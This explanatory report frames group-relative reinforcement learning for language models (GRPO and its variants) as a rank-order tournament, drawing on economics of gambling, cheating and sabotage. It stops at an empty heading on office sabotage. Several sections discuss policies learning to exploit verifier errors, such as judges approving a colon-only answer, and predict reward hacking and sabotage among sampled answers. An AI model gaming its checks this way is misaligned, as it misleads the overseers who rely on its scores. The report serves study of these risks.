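# Group-relative rewards in language-model training as a rank-order tournament

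## How group-relative training and rank-order tournaments work

Group-relative training is a form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model answers the same prompt several times, a checker scores the answers, and training makes each answer more or less likely depending on how its score compares with the others'. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, call this the default way to fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning. The best-known version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The makers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 combined it with rewards from automatic checkers, and most open reasoning models now rely on training with such rewards, according to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies.

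Group-relative training resembles a rank-order tournament, a contest with fixed prizes that depend only on the order of finish, like a promotion that goes to the best of several managers. Economists have studied such contests since 1981, and one of their worries is that contestants may gamble, cheat or sabotage one another to finish ahead. Language models might do the same if training rewards answers for beating other answers, or the comparison may be only a statistical device that makes training steadier without creating a contest. This matters in practice because checkers make mistakes, so a contest they judge may reward the wrong things.

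### One training step

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because for any prompt it assigns a probability to every answer it could give. Each training step starts with a batch of prompts, such as mathematics problems with known solutions. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of G answers. It draws each one at random from its own probabilities, so the answers differ in their reasoning and often in their result. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives eight and sixteen as conventional group sizes. This repetition happens only in training.

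A verifier then scores every answer. It may be a program that compares the final result with an answer key, a test suite that runs the submitted code, or a second language model acting as a judge. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple rule for mathematics that gives a reward of 1 if the answer contains the correct final result and 0 if it does not.

Next, the training program converts the G rewards into G advantages, which are signed weights. The update makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines the strength of the update. The program applies the same advantage to every token (roughly, every word or piece of a word) in the answer, so good reasoning in a failed answer becomes less likely along with the rest. The optimizer then changes the model's parameters,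 and the slightly altered policy writes the answers for the next batch.

The update is based on the policy gradient, the direction of change in the parameters that raises the expected reward fastest. Computing it exactly would require summing over every answer the model could write, so training estimates it from samples. For a sampled answer y with probability π(y) under the policy π, the gradient of log π(y) is the direction that makes y more likely. Multiplying this gradient by the reward of y and averaging over many samples gives the estimate.

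This estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. Suppose a verifier gives a right answer a reward of 101 and a wrong one 100. Each update then pushes strongly towards every sampled answer, right or wrong, so its effect depends mostly on which answers happened to come up. To reduce this noise, the program subtracts a number b, called a baseline, from the reward before multiplying. With b near 100.5, the rewards become about 0.5 and −0.5, so the update makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely.

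The baseline costs nothing on average, provided that it does not depend on the answer in question. Liu and colleagues give the standard proof. The average contribution of the baseline is

b · Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = b · Σ ∇π(y) = b · ∇1 = 0,

where ∇ stands for the gradient and the sums run over all possible answers. The probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. So a baseline changes the noise in the update and leaves its expected direction alone. Much of the case against the tournament reading rests on this one line.

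### Three formulas for the advantage

Before 2024 the baseline usually came from a second neural network. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm at the time, trains a value model alongside the policy to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a report on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO mainly to remove the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy and so takes a great deal of memory and computation. The value model is also hard to train, because it has to make a prediction at every token but the reward usually comes only at the last. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline instead. The DeepSeek team sampled 64 answers to each question, and its model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

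Write rᵢ for the reward of answer i, r̄ for the mean reward of the group and s for the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean. The three common advantages are then:

- GRPO: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s
- Dr. GRPO: Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄
- RLOO: Aᵢ = rᵢ − (the mean reward of the other G − 1 answers)

Liu and colleagues introduced Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". They removed the division by s because it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, where nearly all the rewards agree and s is small. They also removed a division by the length of the answer. RLOO, or REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, is a version of REINFORCE, the oldest and simplest policy-gradient method. Kool, van Hoof and Welling proposed it in 2019, and Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues applied it to language models in *Back to Basics* (2024). They argued that it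 makes sense to treat a whole answer as a single action, since only complete answers earn a reward.

Leaving an answer out of its own baseline has a purpose. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it makes the baseline independent of the answer under evaluation, which is just the condition that the proof above requires. The group mean in the first two formulas does include the answer's own reward, and so seems to break the condition. The breach turns out to be harmless. If bᵢ is the mean of the other answers, the rewards of the group add up to rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ, and a line of algebra gives

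rᵢ − r̄ = ((G − 1)/G) · (rᵢ − bᵢ).

For a group of eight, then, each answer's Dr. GRPO advantage is seven eighths of its RLOO advantage, whatever the rewards. A slightly larger step size makes up the difference. The rest of this report calls both advantages mean-centred.

Dividing by s multiplies the advantages by a factor that varies between groups with their rewards. A baseline would shift the advantages instead, so the division can't be justified as a baseline. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, therefore classify the RLOO update as unbiased, the mean-centred update as proportional to an unbiased update, and the GRPO update as biased.

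Full implementations usually limit how far one update may move the policy, and some penalize drift away from a reference model. GRPO adds that penalty to the training objective, so it does not enter the advantages. The version of RLOO used by Ahmadian and colleagues subtracts the penalty from each reward before computing advantages, so rᵢ already includes it. The worked example below leaves the penalty out.

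### A group of eight with pass or fail rewards

Suppose a pass has a reward of 1 and a fail has a reward of 0. If k of the eight answers pass, the group's pass rate is p = k/8. The mean reward is p, and the population standard deviation, which divides by 8 and not by 7, is √(p(1−p)). Under GRPO, a pass therefore gets (1−p)/√(p(1−p)), which simplifies to √((1−p)/p), and a fail gets −√(p/(1−p)). The mean-centred values are 1−p for a pass and −p for a fail.

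| Passes out of 8 | GRPO, pass | GRPO, fail | Mean-centred, pass | Mean-centred, fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

The advantages within each group add up to zero, so one pass at +2.65 balances seven fails at −0.38. A pass gets a larger advantage when fewer of the other answers in its group pass. In both versions, a pass grouped with seven fails gets seven times the advantage of a pass grouped with six other passes and one fail.

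The two versions differ in the gap between the rewards for a pass and a fail. In the mean-centred columns, that gap is 1 in every mixed group. GRPO also divides by s, so its gap is 2 when the group splits evenly and about 3.02 when only one answer passes or only one fails.

The overall update can be small even when one answer has a large advantage. Bay and Yearick show that, for pass/fail rewards, the GRPO update from one prompt equals s times the difference between two average directions, one favouring the passing answers and the other favouring the failing answers. With four passes in eight, s is 0.50, and with one pass in eight it is 0.33. The mean-centred update scales with s squared, so the figures are 0.25 and 0.11. Both methods move the policy most when the group is evenly split, but GRPO's update shrinks proportionally less when the group is lopsided.

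When all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the group gives no signal. (GRPO would then divide zero by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the advantages zero.) If the policy solves a problem with probability q, a group of eight is unanimous with probability q⁸ + (1−q)⁸, which is under 1% when q is 0.5 and about 66% when q is 0.95. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with solve rates measured on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. At a group size of 8, 44% of the problems would give no signal. Raising the group size to 64 still leaves 17%, largely because the model never solves some problems and always solves others. A variant of GRPO called DAPO discards unanimous groups and samples more prompts to replace them.

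### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers are programs or models, and they sometimes reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). A pass therefore doesn't always mean a correct answer, although this section has treated it that way so far.

Programs that check mathematics answers produce both false negatives and false positives. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning and tested whether four widely used checkers still accepted them. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. One common false negative was rejecting an expression with a period after it when the same expression was accepted without the period. Xin also found a checker that accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000, because it tolerates a relative error of one part in ten thousand. It accepted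 every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and rejected every one when the correct answer was smaller.

Test suites for code also produce false negatives and false positives. In February 2026 OpenAI explained why it had dropped SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real software and a test suite judges the repair. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a task that asks for a fix to one fault in a function of the mathematics library SymPy, but whose tests check for fixes to three. Models often fixed the fault described and failed the tests for the other two, which is a false negative. OpenAI audited a subset of the problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those audited had tests that reject working code. False positives come mostly from tests that check too little. For example, a suite that never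 gives a sorting function a list with repeated values will pass a function that deletes the repeats. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an audit of the related benchmark SWE-bench Pro, lists low-coverage tests among the main faults because they can pass incomplete fixes. These benchmarks measure finished models, but training on code also relies on test suites, which can fail in the same ways.

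Both rule-based checkers and language-model judges can err in either direction, though the checkers tend to reject correct answers and the judges tend to accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in which a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language-model judge had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

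The kind of error a verifier makes matters as well as how often it errs. A random error occurs with a probability that depends only on whether the answer is correct. An exploitable error is one that the policy can learn to trigger. For example, some language-model judges approve a response containing only a colon, and a policy that discovers this during training can produce more such responses. Many errors fall between the two. The missing fixes in the SymPy task are systematic, but a policy that sees only the task description has no obvious way to exploit them for reward.

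The table for a group of eight shows how much weight one verifier error can carry. If all eight answers are wrong, a perfect verifier would fail them all and the group would have no effect on training. If the verifier wrongly accepts one, that answer receives +2.65 under GRPO, which is the highest value a passing answer can receive in a group of this size and the same value a lone correct answer would have received. Similarly, if all eight answers are correct and the verifier wrongly rejects one, that answer receives −2.65. Under mean-centred training, the same errors carry weights of +0.875 and −0.875.

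### The tournament and the proposed correspondence

The theory of rank-order tournaments began with two economists, Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen, who asked why firms so often pay people by rank. Suppose a firm promises $10,000 to whichever of two salespeople sells more this year and $2,000 to the other. The winner collects the same sum after winning by one sale or by a hundred. The $8,000 difference, which economists call the prize spread, gives each of them a reason to work harder. Raising both prizes by $5,000 would make the job more attractive but wouldn't make them compete harder. Under a piece rate, each would instead earn a commission on every sale and have no reason to care how the other was doing.

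Sales depend on luck as well as effort, so the better worker does not always win. But the firm benefits because it only has to rank the two workers, which can be much easier than measuring what each contributed. A recession that cuts everyone's sales equally, which economists would call a shared shock, also doesn't change the ranking. The drawback is that each worker gains as much from a rival's bad year as from their own good year, so they have little reason to help each other and some reason to sabotage each other.

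In the proposed correspondence between GRPO and a tournament, each sampled answer is a contestant, its reward is its measured output, the verifier is the judge, and the advantage is the prize. The prize spread is the gap between the advantages of a pass and a fail. The shared shock also has a counterpart. If a harsh judge model takes half a point off every answer in a group, the group's mean also falls by half a point, so no advantage changes.

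Matching up the vocabulary does not show that the correspondence holds. Salespeople decide how hard to work and what risks to run, whereas the eight answers make no choices and all come from one policy. In the paper that put the tournament reading into print, Gao and colleagues prove that mean-centred training sets answers against each other when the reward of one answer depends on the rest of its group, as it does when a designer adds a bonus for being different from the others. When the reward depends only on the answer itself, they repeat the classical argument that subtracting the mean of the other answers lowers the noise and leaves the expected update unchanged. Pass/fail grading against an answer key or a fixed test suite is of the second kind, so by that argument it involves no contest unless dividing by the standard deviation brings one back.

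## What tournament theory predicts when judging is noisy

The basic model of a rank-order tournament has two workers, two prizes and some luck. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) used it to work out how hard workers try when effort only partly decides who wins. Most of the later results about gambling, cheating and sabotage come from letting the workers choose something besides effort.

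### Effort, luck and the prize spread

Each worker's output is effort plus luck:

qᵢ = eᵢ + εᵢ

The worker chooses e, and ε is a random amount that averages zero. Effort has a cost C(e), and each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. The worker with the higher output receives W1 and the other receives W2. If P is the probability of winning, a worker's expected payoff is

P·W1 + (1 − P)·W2 − C(e).

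The first worker wins when the rival's luck exceeds their own by less than their lead in effort, that is, when ε₂ − ε₁ < e₁ − e₂. Write g for the probability density of this difference in luck. A little more effort then raises the first worker's chance of winning at the rate g(e₁ − e₂), and each point of extra chance is worth the prize spread, W1 − W2. The worker keeps adding effort until the gain from one more unit equals its cost. Two workers with the same costs end up choosing the same effort, so the gap between them is zero and

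(W1 − W2) · g(0) = C′(e),

where C′(e) is the cost of one more unit of effort.

The term g(0) measures how likely a near tie is. Extra effort changes a worker's pay only when it turns a narrow loss into a narrow win, so it gains the worker little when contests are rarely close. The equation includes the spread between the prizes but not their levels.

Suppose each worker's luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then g(0) = 1/(2σ√π), which is 0.282 when σ is 1. Let effort cost e²/2, so that one more unit costs e, and let the prize spread be 10. Each worker then chooses an effort of 2.82. If σ doubles to 2, near ties become half as likely and effort falls to 1.41. Doubling the spread to 20 brings effort back to 2.82. Since both workers always choose the same effort, each wins half the time, and the winner is determined by luck alone.

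Widening the spread to offset noise can make the losing prize negative, though. Lazear and Rosen show that firms competing for risk-neutral workers would set the spread at V/g(0), where V is the value of a unit of output, and that effort would then be the same as under a piece rate. If V is 2.82, the prizes are 12.96 and 2.96 when σ is 1. When σ is 2, they are 17.96 and −2.04, so the loser would have to pay the firm.

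The equation also stops predicting what workers will do when there is too little luck. With σ at 0.5 and a spread of 10, it gives an effort of 5.64, which would cost each worker 15.9. Workers would do better to make no effort. Lazear and Rosen write, "Contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor." Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, note that players drop out when noise is too small, which lowers effort. Noise therefore weakens effort only once it exceeds some minimum.

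Unequal ability reduces effort in much the same way as noise. If one worker produces 3 units more than the other at the same effort, the contest is less often close, and g(3) replaces g(0) in the equation. With σ at 2 and a spread of 10, both workers then cut their effort from 1.41 to 0.80. The stronger worker can ease off and still probably win, while the weaker one is unlikely to win even with more effort. Handicapping the stronger worker by 3 units would restore the original effort.

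### What counts as more noise

More noise means a larger standard deviation in the normal example, but not in general. Drugov and Ryvkin compare two kinds of luck that both range from −1 to 1. The first has a triangular distribution, with most outcomes near zero, while the second has most outcomes near the two ends. The second has three times the variance (1/2 against 1/6), yet both lead to the same effort in a contest of two or three players with a single prize. With four or more players, the triangular luck leads to lower effort despite its smaller variance.

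Near ties also explain this. In a large contest, the winner's luck is usually close to the maximum. The triangular distribution puts few outcomes there, so the best player often finishes clearly ahead of the second best. The other distribution crowds players together at the top, so a little more effort can decide first place.

One kind of luck is more dispersed than another if the distance between any two of its percentiles is at least as large as the distance between the same two percentiles of the other, and sometimes larger. They prove that, provided a steady solution exists, one kind of luck leads to lower effort than another for every number of players and every set of prizes if and only if it is more dispersed in this sense. A normal distribution with a larger standard deviation meets this condition, so the earlier figures still hold.

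The test matters most when noise has heavy tails, meaning extreme results are much more common than under a normal distribution. As more players join, the expected gap between the best and second-best player shrinks if luck is normally distributed but grows if it follows a power law. Under a power law, a single top prize motivates players poorly because first place is seldom close, and prizes further down the ranking motivate them more.

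A designer may not know which kind of noise to expect. In *Robust Tournaments*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2026) look for the prizes that maximize effort under the worst noise consistent with a limit on its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. The solution gives a prize to every rank except the last, with a distinct prize for first place. With the same quadratic costs as above, offering only a top prize could reduce worst-case effort by up to 35.5% with four players and up to 98.9% with ten.

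### Shocks that hit everyone

A shared shock cancels because the result of a contest depends only on the difference between the outputs. If the shock adds s to both, that difference is

(e₁ + s + ε₁) − (e₂ + s + ε₂) = e₁ − e₂ + ε₁ − ε₂,

and s has gone. Lazear and Rosen give the examples of a biased supervisor and of a mechanical counter that runs too fast or too slow, either of which would change everyone's pay under a piece rate.

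A contest protects workers from the shared shock but exposes each of them to the rival's luck. If individual luck has variance 1 and the shared shock has variance 9, a worker faces a variance of 10 under a piece rate and 2 in a contest. Without the shared shock, the variances are 1 and 2, so the contest is noisier. Comparing workers therefore reduces noise only if the shared shock varies more than individual luck does.

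Relative pay works better with more rivals because their luck mostly averages out. If each person's luck has a variance of 1, someone paid on the difference between their own output and the average of seven colleagues faces a variance of 1 + 1/7. In *Prizes and incentives* (1983), Nalebuff and Stiglitz found relative pay preferable to individual rewards when the environment is very uncertain. They also found that with many contestants, the outcome may approach what a firm could achieve with perfect information.

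The cancellation is arithmetic, so it holds however people behave, as long as the shock is shared. A recession that halves everyone's sales leaves the ranking intact but halves the gaps, so it would still affect pay based on distance from the average. A recession that hits one sales territory harder than another can change the ranking itself.

### Choosing how much risk to take

Workers in the original model cannot choose how much luck affects their output, but real contestants often can. For example, a salesperson can spend the year on many small accounts or chase one very large one. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, let players choose both the average and the spread of their output, and found that they take too much risk and make too little effort.

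The figures from the first example show why. Suppose the prizes are 10 and 0 and each player picks a standard deviation of 1 or 2. Each player sees the other's choice and then decides how hard to work.

| Standard deviations chosen | Effort of each player | Chance of winning | Expected payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2.82 | 50% | 1.02 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.78 | 50% | 3.41 |
| 2 and 2 | 1.41 | 50% | 4.01 |

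Higher risk makes effort matter less here, so both players benefit from working less, though neither player's odds of winning improve. Each player does better by choosing the higher risk whatever the other does, and the firm pays the same prizes for half the output. *Optimal Risk Taking in an Uneven Tournament Game with Risk Averse Players* (Kräkel, 2007) compares this to implicit collusion. It works only if the players find effort burdensome and foresee that more risk now will mean less work later for both of them.

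Hvide's remedy is to give the highest prize to the most moderate output. Even an extremely good result then loses, so players keep their risk low and work harder. Hvide and Kristiansen (2000) point out in *Risk Taking in Selection Contests* that such schemes have a drawback, because a contestant who has done too well gains by throwing output away. A fund manager could do this by running up trading costs.

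In a contest with too little luck, players may have no steady level of effort and may vary it at random instead. *Gambling in Contests* (2022) considers players who can add a fair gamble to what they have produced but can't lose more than they produced. These players no longer need to vary their effort at random, which makes the contest more efficient. There is more doubt about whether gambling does harm than about how much players gamble. According to Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024), later theory finds risk-taking pervasive in a general class of contests where players can influence their risk.

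With more than two players, risk can pay even if effort costs nothing and all the players are equal. Take eight players whose scores have the same average and a standard deviation of 1. Each has a 12.5% chance of finishing first. If one of them raises their standard deviation to 2, that player's chance rises to about 26%, because a very good score now wins more often and a very bad one is no worse than finishing second. The number of prizes decides which way this works:

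- If only first place wins, the riskier player's chance of a prize goes up from 12.5% to 26%.
- If the top four win, it stays at 50%.
- If everyone except the last wins, it goes down from 87.5% to 74%.

A player who alone doubles their standard deviation gains at the expense of the other seven, but if all eight do so, each has the same chance of winning as before.

This makes contests less reliable for finding talent. Hvide and Kristiansen study a contest in which players choose only how much risk to take. High-ability players beat low-ability players if everyone plays safe. Anyone can gamble on an exceptional result, but high-ability players succeed at it more often. Adding a third contestant to a field of two makes it more likely that at least one has high ability, but it can also increase gambling so much that the winner is less likely to have high ability.

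### Favourites and underdogs

A player who is behind has a more direct reason to gamble. Jacober and Santos-Pinto, in *Less Risk, More Effort*, credit Stephen Bronars with the first analysis of this case, in 1986. In his model, the trailing player takes risks to catch up and the leader plays safe to protect the lead.

Suppose one of two salespeople is 2 units ahead at midyear and both will work equally hard for the rest of the year. Luck in the second half has a standard deviation of 1 for each. The trailing salesperson then has an 8% chance of winning, but can raise it to 26% by switching to a risky strategy with a standard deviation of 3 and the same average. Even if the risky strategy lowers their average result by 1 unit, their chance of winning is still 17%. It would have to lower the average by about 2.5 units to cancel the benefit. If the leader switched to the risky strategy instead,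 with no change in average, their chance of winning would fall from 92% to 74%.

This requires one player to be behind, but it doesn't require effort to carry a disutility or either player to foresee the rival's response. If nothing limits the risk, the weaker player takes as much as possible and the contest becomes a lottery. Hvide and Kristiansen call this result annoying and avoid it by restricting the choices in their model.

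The rule becomes more complicated when players also choose how hard to work. Kräkel and Sliwka (2001), in *Risk Taking in Asymmetric Tournaments*, separate two effects of risk. The likelihood effect is the change in each player's chance of winning. In their model, it always favours risk for the underdog and safety for the favourite. The effort effect is the change in how hard both players work. The players' interests agree on this effect because both want to save effort.

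When the gap is small and the prize large, the effort effect can lead the favourite to choose high risk too. Suppose the favourite is half a unit ahead, the prize spread is 10, and each contestant can choose a standard deviation between 1 and 2. The underdog chooses 2. If the favourite also chooses 2 rather than 1, their chance of winning drops from 58.8% to 57.0%, but their effort falls from 1.74 to 1.39 and their expected payoff rises from 4.37 to 4.74.

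When the gap is large, more risk increases effort instead, because it gives the underdog a better chance of winning and both players work harder. If the prize is also large enough compared with the cost of effort, Kräkel and Sliwka find that the underdog may prefer to play safe as well. Kräkel later found other exceptions when the players value winning differently and so choose different levels of effort. Jacober and Santos-Pinto found one for overconfident players, who may play safe because each mistakenly expects to be the favourite.

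Someone who expects to fall short can have a reason to take risks even without a rival. Suppose a salesperson gets a bonus only for reaching a fixed quota and expects to fall 2 units short. If their sales have a standard deviation of 1 unit, their chance of getting the bonus is about 2%. With a standard deviation of 3 units, it is about 25%. Lazear and Rosen noted that a fixed standard can motivate effort as well as an opponent can. Risk-taking is therefore evidence of a contest only if it depends on how the others are doing.

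### Sabotage and cheating

Sabotage is the most distinctive danger of relative pay, because a rival's loss helps a worker as much as an equal gain of their own. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gurtler, 2012) defines it as a deliberate act that reduces a rival's chance of winning. A saboteur can make the rival's efforts less effective, make them more costly, or deny the rival resources.

In the earlier example, with a spread of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, each worker's effort is 1.41. If each worker can also destroy some of the other's output, and destroying a unit is as hard as producing one, each produces 1.41 and destroys 1.41. The firm then pays the prizes and gets nothing on average.

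Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, proposed narrowing the prize spread. A narrower spread discourages effort, but it also discourages uncooperative behaviour, and he showed that some narrowing is efficient when workers' pay depends on comparisons with one another. In the example above, if sabotage costs twice as much as effort, the most efficient spread is a third of what it would be if sabotage were impossible.

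The benefit of sabotaging one rival depends on group size. In a group of eight, lowering all seven rivals' outputs by one unit helps a player as much as raising their own by one unit. If the players are equal, slightly lowering just one rival's output therefore helps only a seventh as much as raising their own by the same amount. When players are unequal, there is a more obvious target, and a later version of the same survey, *Sabotage in contests* (2015), reports that most sabotage is aimed at the ablest contestant.

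Cheating raises a contestant's own measured output without doing the work the organizer wants. *Cheating in contests* (Gilpatric, 2011) treats it as something contestants choose along with effort. Cheating can benefit a contestant only if the organizer can't observe everything. Suppose two equal workers compete, each worker's measured output has a standard deviation of 1, and a trick adds 1 unit to it. If the rival is honest, the trick raises the cheater's chance of winning from 50% to 76%. With prizes of 10 and 0, this raises the cheater's expected prize by 2.6. If a cheater who is caught receives the loser's prize, the trick still raises the expected prize whenever the chance of getting caught is below 34%.

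If both workers use the trick, each one's chance of winning returns to 50%. The organizer sees better results although the work has not improved. The value of cheating therefore depends on what the others do. *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments* shows that this can produce several equilibria, so similar contests under the same rules may end up with different amounts of cheating.

Stowe and Gilpatric (2010), in *Cheating and Enforcement in Asymmetric Rank‐Order Tournaments*, find that the leader has more incentive to cheat than the trailing player when audits are unlikely, and less when audits are likely. A leader who cheats and might be caught risks losing a prize they would probably have won honestly. *Why Zero Tolerance Of Misconduct Is Undesirable In Contests* shows that forbidding every kind of misconduct may not minimize it.

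Noisy judging makes large tricks more attractive if the organizer widens the prize spread to compensate. With a noise standard deviation of 1 and a spread of 10, a trick that adds 3 units to measured output is worth 4.8 against an honest rival. Doubling both the standard deviation and the spread leaves effort at 2.82, as shown earlier, but raises the trick's value to 7.1. The prize spread doubles, while the trick's effect on the odds of winning falls by less than half. The effect falls so little because, under less noise, the trick was larger than it needed to be to make victory very likely.

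A worker also gains from cheating under a piece rate, since pay rises with measured output whether or not the output is real. In a contest, the gain also depends on the rivals, because the same trick is worth more when it decides a close contest than when the cheat would have won or lost anyway.

### Five predictions

The results above rest on different assumptions, which matters because the sampled answers in group-relative training are not workers. In the table, foresight means anticipating how other players will respond, so a player who only repeats what has worked before doesn't have it.

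| Result | Costly effort? | Foresight? | Unequal players? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise lowers effort and a wider spread restores it | Yes | No | No | Enough luck for a steady solution |
| Comparison cancels shared shocks | No | No | No | The shock affects everyone equally |
| Two equal players both gamble | Yes | Yes | No | They choose risk before effort |
| The underdog gambles and the favourite plays safe | No | No | Yes | Costly effort can reverse it |
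| Players gamble for a few top prizes | No | No | No | More than two players |
| Players sabotage one another | No | No | No | One player can affect another's score |
| Players cheat | No | No | No | The judge misses some cheating |

Applied to group-relative training, the theory leads to five predictions:

1. Noise: random errors by the verifier slow down learning, and a wider prize spread makes up for them. A policy that learned just as fast from noisy scores as from clean ones would contradict this, and so would one that a wider spread did not help.
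2. Shared shocks: adding the same amount to every score in a group doesn't change what the policy learns. The prediction is wrong if a uniformly harsh or generous verifier leads to a different policy.
3. Risk: training favours answers with more variable scores when few answers in a group can win, and steadier ones when most can, even at some cost to the average score. If the share of winners has no effect on how variable the scores become, the prediction fails. If the same change appears when rewards ignore the rest of the group, a contest is not the cause.
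4. Gaming: the policy learns to trigger exploitable errors. It does so faster when the prize spread is wider, and gains less from it as more of the group does the same. Reward hacking that proceeds at the same pace whatever the spread and whatever the other answers do would count against the tournament account.
5. Sabotage: if one answer can lower the rewards of others in its group, training makes answers that do so more common, especially in small groups. The prediction fails if such answers don't spread when they have the opportunity, or if they spread just as much when each answer's advantage ignores the others' rewards.

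## What contests between people show

People in contests gamble and undermine their rivals much as tournament theory predicts, though often for reasons the theory leaves out. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which students play for small sums. Experimenters can set the prizes and the amount of luck, and can give people the same task without a rival to see whether they behave differently. Contestants in real competitions are experienced and care about the result, but they chose to enter, and those who trail usually differ in ability from those who lead, so it is harder to isolate the effect of the incentives.

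### Gambling in the laboratory

Nieken and Sliwka (2008), in *Risk-Taking Tournaments*, tested the prediction that underdogs gamble and favourites play safe. In each contest, two players simultaneously chose between a safe and a risky strategy, and in some contests one player started ahead. The players mostly followed the theory, and those who were behind tended to take more risk.

The theory also predicts that the leader should copy the trailing player's choice of strategy when their risky strategies are likely enough to succeed or fail together, as when two fund managers buy the same shares. Suppose the leader is 1 unit ahead, the safe strategy adds nothing, and the risky one adds an amount that averages zero with a standard deviation of 2. If only the trailing player gambles, the leader wins 69% of the time. If the leader gambles too, that falls to 64% when the outcomes are independent,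 but rises to 87% when their correlation is 0.9, because most of the luck then affects both players equally and cancels out. Above a correlation of 0.5, the leader does best by matching the trailing player's choice and the trailing player does best by choosing differently, so each has to guess what the other will do.

People also gamble when they have no rival. Embrey and colleagues had 240 students in Maastricht do the same task in pairs and alone. A number on a screen started at 15 and rose or fell by 1 every quarter of a second. Students could freeze the number at any time, and in pairs, the higher frozen number won €1.50. The number was more likely to fall than to rise, so waiting lowered the average result but could still help a student win. With a 47% chance of a rise at each step, a student who waits until the number reaches 16 or 0 beats a rival who stopped at 15 about 87% of the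 time, even though the student's average result drops to 13.9.

In the solo version, a student's chance of the same prize was the frozen number divided by 30. Waiting could then only do harm, yet students waited about as often:

| Chance of a rise at each step | Did not stop at once, contest | Did not stop at once, alone |
|---|---|---|
| 49.6% | 95.5% | 94.8% |
| 47% | 82.0% | 79.2% |
| 33.8% | 26.2% | 36.2% |

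Most of this gambling therefore can't be attributed to the contest. The middle row, where the theory predicts the greatest losses from gambling, does show some sign of a strategic motive. Students who played the contest first were 12.5 percentage points more likely to wait in it than when they later played alone. Students who played alone first showed no significant difference.

Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, went further and designed a contest in which betting nothing is the best choice whatever the others do. Their 192 Norwegian students started each round with 100 points and could bet any of them on a lottery with a 20% chance of paying out. The student with the most points won a cash prize. Betting nothing is best because a group of two or four will often have no lottery winner. Yet students bet an average of 17.8 points with two players and 36.7 with four. The average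 rose to 50.5 when four players also learned the winner's total after each round, and 93% of students in that version bet something in the first round.

Players bet more in the next round after they saw a high winning total. They were copying a lucky gambler without seeing how much the unlucky ones had lost. Group-relative training also makes winning answers more likely, but each update counts the losing answers too, so it should be less prone to this mistake.

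Two other experiments bear more closely on the prediction that the number of prizes affects risk. *Risk-taking in tournaments* (Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann, 2016) found that people take more risk when a smaller proportion of contestants win. *Grind or Gamble?* (Andersson, Holm and Wengström, 2016) let players invest in a higher average, a wider spread or both, and players spent substantially on spread. A scheme with three prize levels gave the organizer some control over both investments, but players were slow to change their habits.

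### Gambling in sport

In bench-press competitions, lifters declare a weight before each of three attempts, which gives an unusually clear measure of the risk they take. A heavier weight earns a better rank if the lift succeeds, but the lift is less likely to succeed. Nishihata and Otani (2024), in *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, used official records whose largest category covers 175,983 lifters. Lifters chose heavier weights on their second and third attempts when a rival was just above or just below them. Those trying to overtake a rival failed more often, while those defending their place succeeded slightly more often.

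The chasers behave as the theory predicts underdogs will. The defenders fit it less well, since favourites are supposed to play safe, although a lifter under threat may need a heavier lift to stay ahead. When Nishihata and Otani simulated competitions without pressure from rivals, many lifters chose lighter weights and still succeeded less often, so rivals seem to affect how well people lift as well as how much they risk. The real competitions were amateur events without prize money, so the lifters were competing for rank alone.

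*The Influence of Ability, Rank, and Gender on Risk-Taking in Contests* (Feess, Jost and Müller, 2016) measures risk in the Ski World Cup by how likely a racer was to drop out. Less able skiers took more risk in the first race, and lower-ranked skiers took more risk in the second. Both patterns match the underdog prediction, but weaker skiers may also fall more often without taking extra risk. A clean test would have to assign contestants to first and last place at random, which is possible only in a laboratory.

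### Sabotage among office workers

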